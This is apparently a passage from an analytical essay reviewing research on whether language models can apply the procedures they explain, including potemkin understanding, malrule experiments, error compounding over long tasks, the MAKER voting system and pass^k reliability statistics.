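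There is some evidence that reasoning models narrow the gap between stating a procedure and applying it. In one puzzle, Alice has four sisters and one brother, and the task is to work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is five, because Alice is also his sister. Many leading models of 2024 often got this wrong, but Zhang, citing Melanie Mitchell (2025), reports that reasoning models can solve it.

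### Keystone questions

Arithmetic is unusual because a single wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues looked for a similar gap in poetry, game theory and psychology. They began by asking why a short exam can show that a person understands something.

Their answer is that people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question can expose the mistake. To make this exact, they define an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that marks each relevant string as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ for which

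$$f\in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{ for all } x\in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

A person who answers every question in $S$ correctly must understand the concept, because any human misunderstanding of it would lead to at least one wrong answer.

The guarantee applies only to interpretations in $F_h$. A model could have an interpretation that no person would hold, one that matches $f^*$ on every question in $S$ but differs from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages. A good exam score would still predict the model's score on similar questions, but it wouldn't show that the model can do the other things a person with the same score could do.

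"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" opens with an example from GPT-4o. The model correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it said that the word didn't rhyme.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" measures how often models define a concept correctly but fail to apply it. Seven models defined 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to classify items as examples of each concept or not, generate examples that met extra constraints, and edit items so that they became examples or stopped being examples.

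The potemkin rate is the share of these questions a model gets wrong, counting only concepts it defined correctly. Guessing gets half the classification questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues double the share for that task, giving $2(1-\text{accuracy})$, so that a model that guesses scores 1. Average rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing. Because of the doubling, the 0.55 means that the models got 27.5% of the classification questions wrong. The table removes the doubling so that all the numbers are ordinary error rates.

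| Model | Classification errors | Generation errors | Editing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

These error rates are high for models that had just defined the concept correctly. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the table, did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3 at classification but considerably worse at editing, so a long chain of thought did not help on every task.

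It is less clear that a person with a correct definition would have done well. Some of the game theory tasks asked for a game with a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which players choose their actions at random, and specified how often one player should take each action. Suppose Player 1 should take the first action 30% of the time. The model has to choose Player 2's payoffs so that both of Player 2's actions are equally good on average:

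$$0.3a+0.7c=0.3b+0.7d$$

Here $a$ and $c$ are Player 2's payoffs from one action, and $b$ and $d$ are the payoffs from the other. A student could correctly define this equilibrium as one in which neither player gains by changing strategy and still not know how to construct such a game. The literary tasks added constraints, such as a theme, a required word and a ban on adjectives, so a model could fail even if it understood the technique.

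The psychology questions have a different weakness, which is that their answers are less clear-cut. Models had to judge whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a particular bias, and the correct answer was the majority view of three experts. DeepSeek-R1 got 41% of these questions wrong, compared with 9% of the classification questions in game theory, where the answers are clearer. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to the concern that the questions were just difficult by citing selected errors that people who understood the concept wouldn't make. Giving people the same test would have addressed this concern better, because the argument depends on how people who can define a concept correctly perform when they apply it.

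They also considered whether one correct definition is too little evidence of understanding. In a simulation, they required a model to define a concept and classify several examples correctly, then checked whether it could get ten more classifications right. Requiring more correct examples at the start improved the results only modestly. Ten out of ten is a strict standard, since a model that is right 90% of the time would meet it only about 35% of the time. Still, the result suggests that adding a couple of easy questions does little to support the inference from stating a concept to applying it.

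Most of these concepts aren't procedures, because they don't specify what to do next. The definition of a haiku, for example, specifies what counts as a haiku but not how to write one. Iterated dominance, where one repeatedly deletes strategies that are worse than some alternative, is much closer to a procedure like column addition. The study is therefore stronger evidence about definitions than about procedures.

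### Models that reject their own examples

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models agreed with themselves. They asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept, and then, in a separate query, asked the same model whether its output was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 31%. The rate was 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5% for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. (They double these figures too, so the published score for GPT-4o is 0.64.)

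The researchers conclude that failures to apply a concept reflect inconsistent ideas of it as well as mistaken ones. That is plausible for GPT-4o, but not for DeepSeek-R1, whose answers were almost always consistent even though it failed more than half of the editing tasks. A model can consistently apply the wrong standard, so consistency is poor evidence that its answers are right.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) proposed that generative models can produce things they don't understand. It found that models could match or beat people at producing text and images, but did worse than people at choosing between candidate outputs or answering questions about them. GPT-4o's rhyme shows the reverse, since the model recognised the fault in a line that it had failed to write correctly. A model's ability to produce something is therefore not reliable evidence that it can judge it,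 or vice versa.

Mancoridis and colleagues then used self-judgement to estimate potemkin rates automatically. They gave each model questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Whenever a model got one right, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded the answers. It was also told to write versions of the answers with a subtle error, and it graded those too. Across nine models, the grades were wrong by this measure 31% of the time, which gives a potemkin rate of twice that, 0.62.

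Mancoridis and colleagues call their estimate of misunderstanding, 0.62, a lower bound because their test misses cases where a model wrongly approves its own mistake. In one case Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then marked the answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues count this as a misunderstanding by the grader. But the grader might also reject an answer because the question was ambiguous, or accept an "incorrect" version because the change left the answer correct. Such cases push the estimate up, so 0.62 is not strictly a lower bound on misunderstanding.

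### Applying a wrong procedure

A model that gets an ordinary sum right may have followed the stated rule or produced a familiar answer some other way. One way to tell these apart is to give the model an unfamiliar or wrong rule to follow. Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026), in *MALRULELIB*, did this with "malrules", the wrong but consistent procedures that teachers find in pupils' work. A pupil who adds the tops and bottoms of fractions separately will write 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, and will make the same mistake on the next problem.

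Chen and colleagues turned 101 documented malrules into programs, so they knew exactly which wrong answer each one should give. In one malrule, a pupil borrows in subtraction without reducing the digit to the left. For 408 − 384, this pupil gets 4 in the units, borrows to get 2 in the tens, and then computes 4 − 3 instead of 3 − 3, which gives 124 instead of 24. (The same malrule turns 9.11 − 9.9 into 0.21, Claude's wrong answer, though that doesn't establish how Claude arrived at it.)

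In the most relevant test, the prompt described a malrule and told the model to apply it. For instance, a model told that a pupil treats $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ as $a+b$ should answer 5 for $\sqrt{x^2+4}$ at $x=3$, although the correct value is about 3.61. Nine models with 4 to 120 billion parameters gave the expected wrong answer 32.3% of the time on average. When asked to solve the same problems correctly, they succeeded 65.7% of the time.

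Chen and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because models struggle to turn a description into exact steps, or because training has made them too inclined to give correct answers. The second explanation would make the result much less worrying, since a bookkeeper wants the correct procedure followed anyway.

Another of their tests suggests that a bias towards correct answers doesn't fully explain the failure to apply a described malrule. The prompt showed one wrong answer by a pupil and asked what the same pupil would answer on another problem. When the two problems had the same form, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, predicted the pupil's wrong answer 77.1% of the time, which was more often than it solved problems correctly (65.0%). The model could therefore give wrong answers, but when the prompt described the malrule instead, it predicted the pupil's answer only 48.8% of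 the time.

Part of that advantage comes from having a similar problem to copy. When the two problems differed in form, the average for all nine models fell from 56.1% to 40.5%. They averaged 32.3% from descriptions, though the comparison isn't exact because the tests used different sets of malrules. Llama 3.3, however, did better with descriptions.

Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-80B, a reasoning model and one that answers more directly, solved almost the same share of problems correctly, 70.1% and 69.8%. But the reasoning version applied described malrules 53.9% of the time, compared with 30.6% for the other. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in working out and following the steps. However, a long chain of thought could also help a model keep to its role as a mistaken pupil, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the two explanations. Sorting the failures would be a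 more direct check. A model that gives the correct answer has probably reverted to the usual procedure, whereas one that gives a wrong answer other than the malrule's has probably misapplied the malrule.

The scores may also understate what the models can do. Eight of the nine models scored between about 64% and 70% on correct solving, even though the largest had 30 times as many parameters as the smallest. These are school problems, so unclear questions or strict answer matching may have kept the scores down. Some of the library's descriptions are also too vague to determine an answer. One says that pupils make sign errors when factoring, and another that they use a wrong conversion factor, often a round number such as 10 or 100. Neither is a procedure, because neither specifies what to do at each step. If the prompts used these descriptions, a model could follow them faithfully and still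 miss the expected answer.

### Which failures newer models share

Some failures no longer occurred in the better models of 2025. GPT-4o couldn't finish a five-digit multiplication even with the steps supplied, but Claude Sonnet 4 could. Reasoning models solved the puzzle about Alice's brother and rarely contradicted their own examples. These failures are therefore not limits of language models in general, and the improvements count heavily against Zhang's view that the architecture makes the gap permanent.

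Other failures persisted in at least some 2025 models. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash could write a correct breakdown of a ten-digit multiplication but couldn't carry one out without tools. DeepSeek-R1 defined concepts that it then failed to use, and the best score for applying a described malrule (a systematic but incorrect procedure) was 53.9%. None of these experiments included a model released in 2026, so they don't show whether the newest models still fail in these ways. To evaluate a particular model, an evaluator needs to give it a new case to work through, because the models tested so far sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at applying what they had explained correctly.

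## Carrying out a long procedure that is fully given

Anyone who infers competence from correct output also assumes that a model that succeeds on short cases will succeed on long ones. Zhang's ten-digit multiplications give reason to doubt this, because Claude and Gemini got nearly every step right but every product wrong. Much of the evidence that models can follow written rules comes from short inputs. For example, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 rules for checking whether the brackets in a sequence match. It was right about all 1,000 sequences, but none had more than 20 brackets. Their other inputs generally had ten items or fewer.

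Researchers can isolate the effect of length by putting the complete procedure in the prompt, confirming that the model gets single steps right, and then increasing the number of steps. If the model then fails, it can't be because it didn't know the rules.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability $p$, its step accuracy. It gets two steps right with probability $p \times p$, and all $n$ steps of a procedure with probability

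$$P(n) = p^n$$

The horizon length $H$ is the number of steps a model can complete without error with some chosen probability $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives

$$H \ln p = \ln s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and usually sets $s$ to 0.5. For a procedure with 196 steps, a step accuracy of 99% gives a success rate of $0.99^{196}$, or about 14%. An even chance of success requires a step accuracy of $0.5^{1/196}$, or about 99.65%, which is one error in roughly 280 steps.

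| Step accuracy | Chance of 196 steps without error | Horizon length at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.004% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 14% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 82% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 98% | 6,931 steps |

When $p$ is close to 1, $\ln p$ is close to $-(1-p)$, so the 50% horizon is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests made of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is, since raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% hardly changes the score on a short task but makes the horizon ten times as long.

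The same arithmetic shows that short tests can mislead evaluators about how a model will perform on long procedures. A model with a step accuracy of 99% completes 20 steps without error 82% of the time, and a model with 99.9% does so 98% of the time, so both look good on a short test. On 196 steps, the first succeeds 14% of the time and the second 82%.

The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects itself, so one error makes the result wrong. Sinha and colleagues note that Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 debate (one of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed"). They use the formula only as a guide, because their own experiments contradict it.

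Self-correction can make the formula far too pessimistic. If a system catches and repairs a share $c$ of its errors, its effective step accuracy is

$$1-(1-p)(1-c)$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $c = 0.9$, step accuracy comes to 0.999, which raises the chance of completing 196 steps from 14% to 82%. People also get through long calculations by checking their work. But if step accuracy falls as the task goes on, a formula based on the first few steps will overestimate the chance of completing it.

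### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues measured step accuracy over a long task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt listed 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and output the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both words is 57.

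Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, had to output each total without written working. All except the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make an error within 15 turns. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would take 69 turns to reach that point.

Larger models carried out the procedure correctly for more turns than smaller ones, including smaller ones that did just as well on the first turn. A test of single steps would not have shown this difference.

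Models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up the number that went with a word, or only had to add two given numbers. When they had to add a given number to their own previous total, accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster when they also had to look the number up. A bookkeeping model could therefore pass separate tests of lookup and addition and still get a running balance wrong.

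Some failures were formatting errors, though these were a small part of the total for most models. Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote its working, such as "39 + 51 = 90", inside the tags reserved for the answer, and the researchers counted this as an error because they had forbidden written steps.

### Errors in the history

Step accuracy fell over the course of the task. The conversation was getting longer and filling up with the model's own mistakes, and either change could plausibly explain the drop. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own totals, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a planted error didn't automatically make later steps count as errors.

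Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect on turn 100 with the same history. When the history contained planted errors, accuracy fell in both small and large models, and it fell further with more errors.

A model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains mistakes it has already made, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that this comes from training on next-token prediction, since a plausible continuation of a text full of errors is another error. A model also never has to build on its own wrong guesses in pretraining, which is consistent with this explanation.

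The horizons were short because of the decline that occurs even with a correct history. Self-conditioning can't explain them, since horizon length counts the steps before the first error and self-conditioning only begins after one. It matters more in work that continues after a mistake. A bookkeeper who corrects a wrong balance and carries on in the same conversation may get further errors from the model because the first one is still in the text.

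Sinha and colleagues also examined records of failed attempts at more realistic tasks. They estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on a set of household tasks. They judged this from descriptions of the failures, so the percentages are much weaker evidence than the results with planted errors.

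Writing a chain of thought before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 reasoning models. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations. Another is that the software deleted the chain of thought from earlier turns, and the new chains didn't refer back to earlier answers, so each turn was more like a fresh start. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

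Non-reasoning Gemma 3 models still made more errors when the history contained errors, even when prompted to think step by step. Telling models to recheck the previous total helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks used up the available context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better. It suits this task unusually well because each new total depends only on the previous total and the next word. A procedure that needs a value from 50 steps earlier would fail if the software had deleted that value.

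### How far 2025 models got in one answer

In a separate test, the prompt gave all the words at once and asked for the final sum. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list on which each model was right at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get beyond six words. With one, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

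These counts describe models available in 2025, and each is based on only 20 to 50 sets of words. They also use a stricter threshold than the usual 50%. If GPT-5's step accuracy were constant, it would make about one error in 10,000 steps, and its 50% horizon would be about three times as long, or roughly 6,800 steps. That would be far better than the models that couldn't last 15 turns without written working.

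Adding a list of numbers is easier than many procedures of the same length, though, because a model can add the numbers in any order, in groups or partly in parallel, and still get the right total. Sinha and colleagues therefore ran a similar test in which models multiplied a series of 2 × 2 matrices, which is harder to do in parallel. Written reasoning again made a large difference, and without it no model could reliably multiply even two matrices.

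They argue that failures on long tasks shouldn't be mistaken for an inability to reason. Their results support this for the running total, where models had the rules and could apply them. But a model that knows what to do and loses the total after 15 turns is not competent to keep a running total for 100 turns under those conditions. On the domain account of capability, a claim that a model is competent at a task has to include the task's length.

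### Up to 95 lines of arithmetic

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, tested 15 openly available models on a wider range of arithmetic. Each procedure started with two numbers, $S_1$ and $S_2$, and every step defined a new value from earlier ones, such as $S_5 = S_4 - S_2$. The 55,000 problems had between 5 and 95 steps each, and the model had to return the last value.

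On average, models' first answers were correct for 63% of 5-step procedures and 20% of 95-step procedures. Models almost never followed a wrong first answer with a correct one in the same output.

No constant step accuracy fits both averages. The 63% average on 5 steps implies a step accuracy of about 91%, which would give a success rate of about 0.015% on 95 steps, but Panda and colleagues observed 20%. This is probably partly because the averages combine very different models and problems. Average accuracy ranged from 1.5% for Mistral 7B to 60% for gpt-oss-120b, so the weakest models failed even on short procedures, while stronger models and easier problems raised the average on long ones.

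Large models declined too. Both gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, lost more than 55 percentage points between 5 and 95 steps.

The researchers also let steps use values from up to seven steps earlier, rather than only from the step before, and average accuracy fell by about 24 points. The procedures had the same range of lengths, so the number of steps can't explain the drop. This suggests that finding the right earlier value is a separate difficulty, which the running total hardly tests.

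Many outputs for the longer procedures were incomplete. Panda and colleagues counted the numbered steps in each output and called it under-executed if it had fewer steps than the procedure. All 15 models produced more under-executed outputs at 95 steps than at 5, and for Qwen3-4B the increase was 54 percentage points. The share of outputs with any readable answer also fell by about 25 points on average, so missing answers could account for up to 25 points of the 43-point drop in accuracy.

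It is hard to tell from the short traces whether the models stopped partway through, because the prompt gave conflicting instructions, to show every intermediate step and to output only the tagged answer. In one printed example, gpt-oss-120b output just the correct answer, 8, which counts as an under-executed trace even though it follows the second instruction.

In that example, a model could also skip a step and still return the correct answer, 8, because the procedure computed a value, $S_6$, that no later step used. Mistral 7B wrote out every step of the same procedure correctly but still gave the wrong answer. It answered 12 before working through the steps, reached 8, and then answered 12 again.

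The scoring works poorly for some of the multiplications. Panda and colleagues compared answers after rounding to three decimal places, but some of the correct answers were as large as $10^{190}$. Rounding gives no leeway with a number that size, so a model has to match every digit the reference program outputs. Repeatedly multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 usually gives a result that soon rounds to zero, so a model could be marked correct for outputting zero without doing the steps. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, so the overall averages depend heavily on which operations the test includes.

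Twelve of the 15 models had 30 billion parameters or fewer, and none was a leading commercial model. The models had no tools and attempted each problem once, and the software always picked the most probable token. The results are good evidence that accuracy falls as procedures get longer across many open models, but they are little evidence of how far the best models of 2026 could get through a long procedure.

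### Calculating MD5 by tool call

MD5 is a standard function that turns a message into a 128-bit code called a digest. Calculating a digest is a strict test of execution because a small error anywhere almost always produces a completely different one, and there is no practical way to guess the right one. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b calculate MD5 digests through a sequence of 196 tool calls.

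For a short message, MD5 keeps four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and updates them over 64 rounds. In each round it calculates

$$b' = b + \big((a + f + K + M) \lll s\big)$$

where $f$ depends on $b$, $c$ and $d$, $K$ is a constant for that round, $M$ is part of the message, and $\lll s$ shifts the binary digits $s$ places to the left, moving those that fall off the end back to the start. All additions keep only the last 32 binary digits. The four numbers for the next round are then $d$, $b'$, $b$ and $c$, in that order. Each round takes three tool calls, and there are two calls before the first round and two after the last.

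In the basic version, tools written in ordinary code did the calculations exactly. The model, which Pai and Xian call the driver, had to make the tool calls in the right order, copy the right numbers into each one and rearrange the four numbers after every round. Since the tools made no errors, if the digest was wrong, the driver must have mishandled the numbers or the order of the calls.

On one company's servers, 34 of the 105 logged sessions produced a digest, and 21 of those digests (62%) were correct. It would be unfair to count all of the other 71 sessions as failures, because some were development runs that the researchers aborted, or to exclude them all, because others went into loops or stopped early. The success rate for serious attempts therefore lies between 20% (21 of 105) and 62%. On another company's servers, only two runs finished, and both digests were wrong.

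If errors were independent, even a 20% success rate over 196 calls would require a step accuracy of about 99.2%, and a 62% success rate would require about 99.75%.

The errors weren't independent, however. The most common fresh error was in rearranging the four numbers, and seven long runs, none of them successful, skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47. Average accuracy per step is a poor summary when a model tends to fail at a particular point, because averaging over the easy steps hides that point.

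### Removing the earlier reasoning

Before each tool call, gpt-oss-120b writes reasoning in a separate part of its output. Some companies' software passes this reasoning back to the model on the next turn, and some deletes it. Pai and Xian report that the driver could track the numbers across all 196 calls when the reasoning stayed in its context, and that success collapsed when the software removed it. They don't say how many runs they compared, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

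Pai and Xian also moved the reasoning, word for word, into the visible part of the model's messages. The driver still failed, usually within the first 12 to 24 calls. This is odd if the reasoning only stores numbers, because the model could still read them. Pai and Xian think that gpt-oss-120b uses the separate channel as its working memory. The new layout may also have been unfamiliar to the model because its training included very few conversations with the reasoning in the wrong place.

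This result seems to conflict with the running-total result, in which Qwen3 reasoning models did well even though the software had deleted their earlier reasoning. But the tasks differ, because the latest total appears in the visible answers, while the four MD5 numbers are spread over several calls and change places every round. The models' training also differs. According to Sinha and colleagues, the Qwen3 models learned in training to reason even when earlier reasoning is missing from the conversation.

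A setting in the surrounding software can make the same model look competent or incompetent. If a model fails on a server that deletes its reasoning, an evaluator has strong evidence about how it performs on that server but only weak evidence about what it could do elsewhere.

### A second model does the arithmetic

In the most demanding version of the experiment, Pai and Xian replaced the exact tools with a second copy of gpt-oss-120b, which they call the worker. For each tool call, the worker did the calculation three times from scratch, and the driver received the most common result. Ordinary code checked the results for the researchers' records but didn't correct them.

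The worker's typical mistake was to compute the correct sum but subtract the wrong multiple of $2^{32}$ when reducing it to 32 bits. Voting removed most of these errors because the other two attempts were usually correct. Driver errors caused most failures of full runs, and correcting all of the worker's arithmetic didn't fix a run once the driver had mixed up the numbers.

Pai and Xian say that the two copies together calculated the digest without an exact arithmetic tool. That would be a striking result for one model in two roles, but they don't report how many times this version succeeded, so we can't tell from the 21 correct digests how often it works.

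### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on a much larger scale. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves, and MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks correctly in one full run.

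The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small, non-reasoning OpenAI model. Each call asked for a single move. The prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a complete strategy: if the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't move the smallest disk. The model wrote out some reasoning, the move and the new position. Outside code then passed the move and position to the next call.

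Each call saw only the current position, so the history never grew. In preliminary tests, the error rate per step stayed about the same as the number of disks increased, unlike in the running total. But a run of a million steps also needs accuracy to be extremely high. At 99.9% per step, the chance of getting every move right is about 1 in $10^{456}$.

MAKER therefore asked for each move several times, until one answer was ahead of every other by $k$ votes. If the model gives the correct answer with probability $p$, and all its errors are the same wrong answer (the worst case), the correct answer wins with probability

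$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

The chance of an error-free solution is the chance that voting selects the correct move at a single step, raised to the power of the number of moves. With a step accuracy of 99.9%, requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, and requiring a lead of three gives about 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer procedure doesn't need many more votes per step.

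The calculation holds only if the model is right more often than not at every step and errors don't repeat too often. Meyerson and colleagues found that errors were much more common in very long responses, so MAKER discarded any response that reached 750 tokens without finishing. It also discarded badly formatted responses, including any that left out a disk or listed one twice in the new position.

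Even so, one move took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the model repeatedly read one list from the wrong end, so it took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2. The correct move eventually won, but if the model had misread that list more than half the time, further votes would have made the wrong move more likely to win.

Sinha and colleagues tried voting on the running-total task with Gemma 3 12B and found only marginal gains. The model had to answer without writing out its working and could see its earlier answers, so several attempts could easily share the same error. MAKER let the model reason and showed it only what it needed for the next move. The two results are compatible, but they mean that MAKER's success doesn't come from voting alone.

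### Is it the model that is competent?

As part of MAKER, gpt-4.1-mini makes a million correct moves in the 20-disk puzzle, but this leaves open whether the model can solve the puzzle or only MAKER can. The model supplied each move and each new position. People wrote the strategy and decided how to split up the work. Outside code kept track of the position, rejected suspicious responses, counted the votes and started the next call.

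A comparison with human work supports crediting MAKER. If three clerks independently calculate every entry and a supervisor compares their results, an accounting office can go a year without an error even though each clerk makes mistakes every week. The office's record shows that the clerks are good at single entries, but not that any of them could keep the books alone.

One could object that an ordinary chain of thought also depends on outside software, which starts a new forward pass for every token. If we still credit the model with a long multiplication done this way, it's not obvious why we shouldn't credit it with a procedure carried out in MAKER's loop.

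MAKER's loop contains more of the procedure than the loop that ordinarily generates text. The software that adds tokens to a text is the same for a sum, a poem or a puzzle, and the model's output determines what comes next and when to stop. MAKER's code is specific to the puzzle. It selects the information for each move, and its format check requires each of the 20 disks to appear exactly once. A longer solution needs more calls, but the calls don't get longer or harder to keep track of.

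Harding and Sharadin's account supports the same conclusion. It treats attached software as only a background condition, so gpt-4.1-mini's reliance on MAKER does not by itself count against its having the ability. But the ability also depends on what the model was "trying" to do, and in MAKER each output is an attempt at one move, never at the whole puzzle. The run therefore shows that MAKER can solve the puzzle, but only that the model can reliably apply the strategy to a given position.

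In the basic MD5 experiment, by contrast, ordinary code did the calculations, while the model kept track of its place in the procedure and carried the numbers forward. A correct digest is therefore good evidence that gpt-oss-120b can manage a long sequence of calls, but no evidence that it can do 32-bit arithmetic. A tool can even do the entire procedure. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) tried passing multiplications to outside programs and often got every answer right, but they point out that this doesn't teach the model to multiply.

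Our bookkeeper may not care how much of the accuracy comes from the model, as long as the accounting software always includes the voting and the checks. The difference matters when someone uses the model without that software. The same gpt-4.1-mini could be nearly flawless in a system like MAKER but lose track of a long reconciliation in an ordinary chat window.

The model can also supply the plan. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues built a system that used calls to gpt-4.1-mini to propose ways of breaking a multiplication into smaller problems and to vote on the proposals, as well as to carry out the steps. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit multiplications in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones, well above what the model achieved in a single call. Outside code still controlled when to split a problem, when to vote and when to stop.

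## How many successes show that a model is reliable

MAKER made its million correct moves in a single full run. Anyone who expects the same from the next run is assuming that a system that succeeds once will succeed repeatedly. That is doubtful for a language model, because the model samples its tokens randomly.

### At least once, or every time

Two measures of repeated attempts have almost the same name and very different meanings. The older one, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k, the probability that all $k$ succeed, to test agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

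$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

Suppose a model reconciles a pair of ledgers correctly 90% of the time and makes eight attempts. The probability that at least one attempt is correct (pass@8) is 0.99999999, while the probability that all eight are correct (pass^8) is $0.9^8$, or about 0.43.

Benchmarks usually report average accuracy over many tasks, which doesn't show how errors are distributed among them. If a model always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest, its average is 90%, but its pass^8, the average chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, is $(1+0.8^8)/2$, or about 0.58.

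| How an average accuracy of 90% comes about | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% success on every task | almost 1 | 0.43 |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | almost 1 | 0.58 |
| 100% on nine tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The average success rate raised to the power $k$ is the lowest pass^k possible for that average, and pass^k is higher when success rates differ between tasks. A bookkeeper would probably prefer the model in the last row, as long as she can find out which ledgers not to give it.

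In practice nobody knows $p$. An evaluator who runs a task $n$ times and sees $c$ successes can estimate both measures by looking at every possible group of $k$ runs:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k \approx \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This needs at least $k$ runs of each task, so a test with five runs can't yield pass^8 without further assumptions.

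### What a run of successes can establish

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model is at least 99% reliable. A model that is exactly 99% reliable gets $n$ independent attempts right with probability $0.99^n$. For a clean run to count against this model, or any worse one, at 95% confidence, that probability has to be 5% or less:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

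To show with 95% confidence that a model is at least 99% reliable, an evaluator needs 299 successes without a failure. If the model fails once, the evaluator needs 473 attempts in total. Ten successes in a row support a reliability of only 74%, and 29 support 90%. Showing 99.9% reliability takes 2,995 successes in a row.

A single success is weak evidence of reliability. MAKER's one full run shows only that it solves the 20-disk puzzle more than 5% of the time. The evidence for a higher rate comes from the measured error rate per move and the voting formula. In Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-4 answered 1,000 questions about brackets correctly, which supports a success rate above 99.7%, but only for sequences as short as those tested.

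These numbers hold only if the attempts are independent and resemble the cases the model will meet in use, and most tests don't meet both conditions. Test items are often variations on a few templates. For example, a test might have 300 sums, 30 from each of ten templates. If the model gets either all or none of the sums in each template right, the evaluator has only ten independent results, and a perfect score supports a reliability of at least 74%. When results within a template are only partly correlated, statisticians divide the number of items $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of items per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 300 sums count as about 19 independent ones.

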